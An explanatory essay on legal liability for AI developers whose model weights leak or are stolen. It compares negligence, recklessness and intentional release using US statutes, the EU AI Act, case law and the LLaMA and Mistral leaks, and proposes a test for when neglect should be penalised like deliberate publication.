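| Grade of fault | What it means | Example with model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failing to take reasonable care, perhaps without noticing the risk | An engineer forgets to delete an old checkpoint, and no routine check catches it |
| Gross negligence | An extreme departure from reasonable care | The company has never tried to find out where its copies are |
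| Recklessness | Knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk | The security chief learns that a copy is exposed and leaves it for next quarter |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result | The company sends the weights to thousands of strangers and asks them not to share the file |
| Purpose | Wanting the result | The company posts the weights for anyone to download |

Legal systems draw these lines in different places. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 American template for criminal laws, has no separate grade for gross negligence but requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care even for criminal negligence. Some courts treat gross negligence as nearly the same as recklessness. The most useful dividing line for a reviewer is whether anyone knew about the risk, because a dated email or repair request can often settle that. In a company, the reviewer also has to ask who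 knew. A warning that reached the head of security is much stronger evidence against the company than one a trainee deleted as spam.

A developer that publishes weights intends to release them, perhaps to help researchers or take customers from a rival, but it rarely wants anyone to misuse them. If someone later uses the weights in a cyberattack, the publisher may have been only reckless about that harm, or even careful but unlucky. It is therefore closer in blame to a company that knowingly leaves weights exposed than the words "intentional" and "negligent" suggest. Good motives do not excuse the publisher. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving software away does not automatically bring immunity from liability, and compares the opposite view to the discredited doctrine that charities could not be sued for the harm they caused.

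The publisher has chosen to give the file to everyone, while the reckless company has accepted a chance that someone will take it. The company is equally to blame only when that chance is so high, or its indifference so complete, that this difference no longer matters.

### Laws that put carelessness beside intent

Several laws already attach the same legal consequences to different degrees of fault. The clearest example is section 793 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*. Anyone who lawfully holds defence information and wilfully gives it to a person not entitled to receive it faces up to ten years in prison. Anyone entrusted with such information who "through gross negligence" lets it be lost or stolen faces the same maximum. So does anyone who knows about the loss and fails to report it promptly to a superior.

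The law punishes some deliberate disclosures more severely than gross negligence. Section 794 allows life imprisonment, and in some cases the death penalty, for giving defence information to a foreign government with intent or reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help another nation.

Prosecutors have also been reluctant to use the gross negligence provision. In July 2016 the FBI's director, James Comey, said that Hillary Clinton and her colleagues had been "extremely careless" with classified emails, but that "no reasonable prosecutor" would bring the case (Los Angeles Times (2016)). He later testified that the government had used the provision only once in the 99 years since its enactment, in a case that involved espionage (Fortune (2016)). He explained that investigators look for evidence that a person knew the conduct was wrong. A similar law for model weights could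 be equally hard to use unless it set a more precise standard than "gross negligence". Section 793 itself would apply to a developer's weights only if a prosecutor could show that they were defence information.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models for breaking the rules "intentionally or negligently". The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Ordinary negligence is enough, so this goes further than the American law. But the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach when it sets the fine, so it can fine an honest mistake less than a deliberate violation. A theft does not by itself prove a breach, because Article 55 requires only adequate protection.

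Courts have also had to decide when avoiding knowledge counts as having it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's deep fryer. It asked a lawyer to check for American patents but did not tell him that it had copied the design. The US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness could satisfy the requirement that the company knew it was encouraging patent infringement. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

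A security chief who strongly suspects that a copy of the weights is public and cancels the scan that would confirm it would fit that description, but a company that never thought to scan would not. The court deliberately distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence, so the case does not support treating ordinary carelessness as knowledge. Its relevance is also limited because it concerned patents, and because knowing that weights are exposed is different from wanting someone to take them.

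US export rules define "knowledge" more broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts. The rules also apply this definition to access information such as passwords and decryption keys. Someone who hands over a key, knowing that this will release controlled technology without permission, needs the same permission they would need to hand over the technology itself.

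These rules apply only to controlled items. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but in May, days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. Even for controlled items, the definition of knowledge does not make the victim of a hack an exporter, and criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

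American courts can award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for an "evil motive" or for "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Ramakrishnan cites this rule in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) when discussing developers that release dangerous models. Under the rule, ordinary negligence is not enough for punitive damages, but recklessness and malice both are, though the size of the award can differ between them.

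These laws support a shared maximum penalty for serious negligence and some deliberate acts, but they do not show that the two are equally blameworthy. Someone may have proposed treating serious negligence and intentional release equally for model weights specifically, and Ramakrishnan comes close. He writes that courts and scholars choosing liability rules must consider the risk from poorly protected weights "no less than risks arising from (intentional) model release". He argues that the law should cover both, but does not argue that both deserve the same penalty.

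### Arguments for equal treatment

Permanent harm is a good reason to demand strong precautions, but it does not by itself justify punishing serious negligence as severely as intentional release. Supporters of equal treatment can argue that the harm is permanent in both cases. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button", and a developer that loses its weights through neglect can't get every copy back either. But death is permanent too, and criminal law still punishes murder more than careless killing.

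A better argument is that small penalties do not deter neglect. The $100 million precaution in the earlier example saves the firm only $20 million a year in expected losses of its own, so skipping it leaves the firm $80 million better off. Suppose a court fines the firm only if it skipped the precaution and a theft followed. The theft happens in one year out of 20, so the fine would have to be $1.6 billion to cancel the gain, or $4 billion if the authorities learn of only 40 per cent of thefts. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation is far too small. The EU's 3 per cent would reach the equivalent of $1.6 billion only for a company with at least about $53 billion in turnover.

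These numbers support large penalties but not equal ones. Everyone notices when a company publishes weights, so a fine slightly larger than the company's gain would deter it. If a firm would earn $300 million by publishing, a fine of $301 million would be enough, far less than the fine needed to deter neglect. Fining neglect before a theft would also be more practical. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching the missing precaution each year, a fine of $160 million would cancel the $80 million gain.

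Treating serious negligence as intentional release could also stop companies from getting around limits on release. A company that may not publish a model might still benefit if the weights leaked, because outside programmers would build tools for the model and a rival's paid product would lose value. The company could share the weights widely and wait for someone to leak them. If each of 1,000 recipients has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing on the file, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. With ten recipients, it is about 5 per cent.

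A company that sends dangerous weights to 1,000 people on those terms is practically certain that the weights will leak. The law can already treat this as knowing conduct, so a new rule for negligence would add little. The difficulty is proving what the company expected. A rule based on wilful blindness would help when executives avoided asking how likely a leak was. A rule that treated all gross negligence as intentional release would also cover companies that did not want the weights to leak.

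### Arguments against equal treatment

A negligent developer is still responsible when its weights are stolen, even though other people chose to steal them and use them in an attack. This is true even though the developer is a victim of crime, unlike a company that publishes its weights. Ramakrishnan points to a well-established rule that a third party's crime does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. The rule applies here because theft is the main danger that weight security exists to prevent.

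The Florida Supreme Court faced the same issue after someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001. One letter killed Robert Stevens, who worked for a media company in Florida. His widow sued the US government and a private laboratory, Battelle, alleging that the anthrax came from a poorly secured laboratory and that samples had been missing from the army's laboratory since 1992. The government replied that it had no duty to protect a stranger from an unknown criminal. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked the Florida court whether a laboratory that handles such material must take reasonable care to prevent its theft. If not, it asked whether a history of missing material would create that duty.

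Justice Anstead (2008), in *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc*, concluded that the laboratories owed the public reasonable care. The court therefore did not have to decide what the missing samples added to the case. He reasoned that the duty grows with the risk and that potential victims could do little to protect themselves once the anthrax was loose. Because the laboratories had created the danger by choosing to work with anthrax, they could not claim to be bystanders who had merely failed to help.

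A developer likewise creates the weights that it must protect, and the public cannot defend itself against a theft it doesn't know about. The case therefore gives good support for a duty of care, but less for equal blame. The court assumed that the widow's allegations were true and left open whether either laboratory had been careless or had supplied the anthrax. The case was about compensation, and the court did not equate a careless laboratory with one that deliberately hands out anthrax.

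The strongest practical objection is that harsh penalties encourage concealment. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits already discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks, because a record of a known danger can expose them to punitive damages. Treating serious negligence as intentional release would increase that pressure. If the penalty for negligently allowing a theft is $4 billion and the authorities have a 30 per cent chance of discovering a hidden one, a company would pay $4 billion if it reported the theft but $1.2 billion on average if it hid it.

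A regulator could halve the penalty for companies that report promptly and add a separate penalty for concealment. Reporting would then cost $2 billion, and hiding the theft would cost more on average if the extra penalty exceeded about $2.7 billion. This gives companies more reason to report a theft they know about, but no more reason to look for one. Regular inspections are therefore still necessary, and Ramakrishnan also concludes that government bodies or neutral experts should check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

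Critics can also object that no developer can currently stop the most capable states. If every successful theft counted as release, a company could do everything feasible and still receive the maximum penalty. A fair rule therefore has to depend on whether a feasible precaution would have helped. But the impossibility of perfect security is not a complete defence. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Similarly, if the theft of a model would be catastrophic, a developer could be negligent for training that model before being able to protect its weights.

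Finally, most people think that intention matters in itself. A company that publishes a dangerous model has chosen to let strangers have it, whereas a negligent company may have tried, badly, to keep it from them. This is a good reason to treat ordinary negligence more leniently, but a much weaker reason to be lenient with executives who understood the danger and kept quiet to protect a share price. They may deserve more blame than a developer that published a model openly after misjudging its risks.

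### Strict liability as an alternative

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson have proposed it for some harms from advanced AI, treating the activity as abnormally dangerous. If strict liability applied to model weights, a developer would have to compensate the victims of a theft, and no one would need to decide whether the developer had been negligent, reckless or unlucky.

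Treating serious negligence as intentional release would also remove a difficult question about causation. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the missing precaution would have prevented the theft. If a company failed to require two people to approve each copy, it could argue that the thief would have bribed both. Weil thinks such problems will often defeat claims against AI developers. Ramakrishnan answers that courts relax the burden when the negligence is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for instance, the court reasoned that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happened, a jury could find that the act caused it.

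His main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but receive only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that one student learns to steal from a cryptocurrency account. If the developer had to pay for every such theft, it might stop offering the lessons. This objection is much weaker for a forgotten copy of the weights, because nobody benefits from it. The objection still partly applies to well-protected weights, since a company must hold them to offer its service.

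Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could say which abilities are abnormally dangerous, and notes that an influential American summary of the law excludes activities in common use from that category. A legislature could avoid both problems by setting a threshold, for instance making developers strictly liable for the theft of any model they had judged too dangerous to publish. But that rule would give companies a reason to judge their models safe, so someone independent would have to assess the danger.

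Bankruptcy creates another difficulty for strict liability. Suppose the firm in the earlier example could pay victims at most $1.8 billion. Under strict liability, the $100 million precaution would reduce its expected payments by $72 million a year and its own losses by $20 million, a total of $92 million, so the precaution would not be worth buying. If the firm had to pay only when it was negligent, the precaution would eliminate all $90 million of its expected payments and save the same $20 million, a total of $110 million, so it would be worth buying. Strict liability would therefore need compulsory insurance or a large reserve fund.

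A legislature could use both strict liability and penalties for fault, because they serve different purposes. Victims need compensation whether or not the developer was at fault, but any penalty beyond that should depend on fault. Existing product liability, which in some cases does not require proof of negligence, would not cover weights stolen by an insider, because it applies to goods that a company has sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan gives insider theft as one reason to keep negligence law central.

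### A test for equal treatment

The definition of recklessness supplies most of a workable test. A company takes a risk knowingly only if it knows about both the danger and the weakness. The risk is unjustified if the company could have removed it at reasonable cost, and leaving it in place after there was time to act shows that the company accepted it. Concealment is separate, because it shows what the company understood and makes the harm worse. A reviewer should ask:

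- Did the company know that the model was too dangerous to publish?
- Did it know about a weakness that gave thieves a substantial chance of taking the weights, or deliberately avoid finding out?
- Could it have closed the weakness or moved the weights at a cost that was small compared with the danger?
- Did it leave the weights exposed for longer than the repair required?
- Did it hide the weakness or the loss from people who could have reduced the harm?

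A company was reckless if the weights got out through the weakness and the answers to the questions about danger, weakness, repair and delay are all yes. The law should then allow the same maximum penalty as for deliberately publishing that model. The actual penalty should usually be lower, because the company did not choose to publish the weights. If the company also hid the weakness or the loss, it should receive the same penalty as a deliberate publisher.

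If the company did not know about the weakness but should have, it was negligent, perhaps grossly so. It should face an ordinary fine and claims for compensation, but not the penalty for intentional release. Otherwise, the law would treat a company that failed to look for weaknesses the same as one that refused to look. If nobody took the weights, the regulator should fine the company for the lapse itself.

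Hiding an unavoidable theft is a serious offence, because a prompt warning might have let power stations repair their software or investigators trace the copy. But it does not make the theft a deliberate release. Section 793 likewise punishes failing to report a loss separately from causing it.

Finding that a company knew of the risk should require strong evidence, since the penalty could destroy the company. Useful evidence includes the results of danger tests, the warning, the repair request and the access logs, all with dates. Missing logs do not prove guilt, but deleting them after receiving the warning is good evidence of concealment.

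### The test applied to four cases

Two of the cases below happened, and two are hypothetical.

| Case | Danger known | Weakness known | Feasible repair | Undue delay | Concealment | Treat as release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | No | Probably | Yes | Hard to say | No | No |
| Mistral's model, 2024 | No | No sign of it | Perhaps | No sign of it | No | No |
| State theft from a well-run SL3 firm | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Not in time | No | No | No |
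| Public storage, 60 days after a warning | Yes | Yes | Yes, in minutes | Yes | Depends on the facts | Yes, if someone takes the weights |

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a family of language models for researchers, who had to apply for access. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta had good reason to expect a leak, because it was giving a copyable file to many people outside its control. It could have let researchers use the largest models on its own machines instead.

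But LLaMA was not too dangerous to publish by any standard Meta or the law then applied. Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for general download in July 2023, so treating the leak as intentional release would have changed little. The same method of sharing would be far more serious with a model that could break into well-defended networks. With enough recipients, a leak would be practically certain, and the developer's conduct would be closer to knowing release than to negligence.

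In the Mistral leak of January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had trained that model from Llama 2 and had already published other models. There is no sign that Mistral ignored a warning about this customer. At most, it may have been negligent in how it chose or supervised the customers who received weights.

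Bengio and colleagues write that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, although RAND had counted the LLaMA leak and arguably the Mistral one as irreversible leaks. Both statements can be true if theft means breaking in, because at Mistral, and apparently at Meta, someone with legitimate access passed on the file. A negligence rule should cover both break-ins and leaks by people with legitimate access, since a company that chooses careless recipients can lose its weights as completely as one that neglects its network.

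Suppose a leading state steals an unreleased model from a firm at SL3. The firm knew the model was dangerous and had said publicly that it could not stop such an attacker. It was building stronger defences on a realistic schedule and told the government about the theft the same day. Nobody could have completed the missing defences in time, so the theft should not count as release. If the spies had instead used a forgotten copy on a contractor's server, the firm would have failed to take an easy precaution. Whether it was reckless would depend on whether it knew about that copy.

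It is harder to judge whether training the model at all was negligent. A court might find that it was if the firm had concluded that theft by a state could kill thousands of people, and went ahead with defences it knew could not stop a state. The firm could reply that a rival would soon have built a similar model with worse security. If so, the theft may have added less harm, but that does not show that the risk was worth taking. A regulator should settle this before training begins. If a court is the first to rule on it, after a theft, the ruling will be too late to protect anyone, and the firm's honesty about its weak defences will count as evidence against it.

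In the last case, a developer stores an unreleased model in a folder that anyone on the internet can open. The developer's own tests have shown that the model can help amateurs make biological weapons. An outside researcher emails a warning to the head of security, who reads it and replies that the team will look into it. Making the folder private would take ten minutes, but nobody does it for 60 days, twice the time that US health-privacy rules allow for correcting a violation, and a stranger downloads the whole model on day 41.

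If the chance that someone would find and copy the weights was 2 per cent for each day the folder stayed open, it was about 13 per cent after a week and 70 per cent after 60 days. Once the head of security read the warning, the company knew that anyone who found the address could download a dangerous model. From then on, leaving the folder open differed from publication mainly in that the company did not advertise the model. The maximum penalty for intentional release should therefore apply, with a reduction only if the company reported the download promptly and helped to trace the copy.

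Small changes in the facts would change the result. If the warning sat unread in a general inbox, the company should have known about the folder but did not, so it was grossly negligent at most. If managers had told staff to stop reading security reports because they expected bad news, that would be wilful blindness. If the head of security asked the researcher to keep quiet and then deleted the download logs, the company should receive the same penalty as if it had posted the weights itself.
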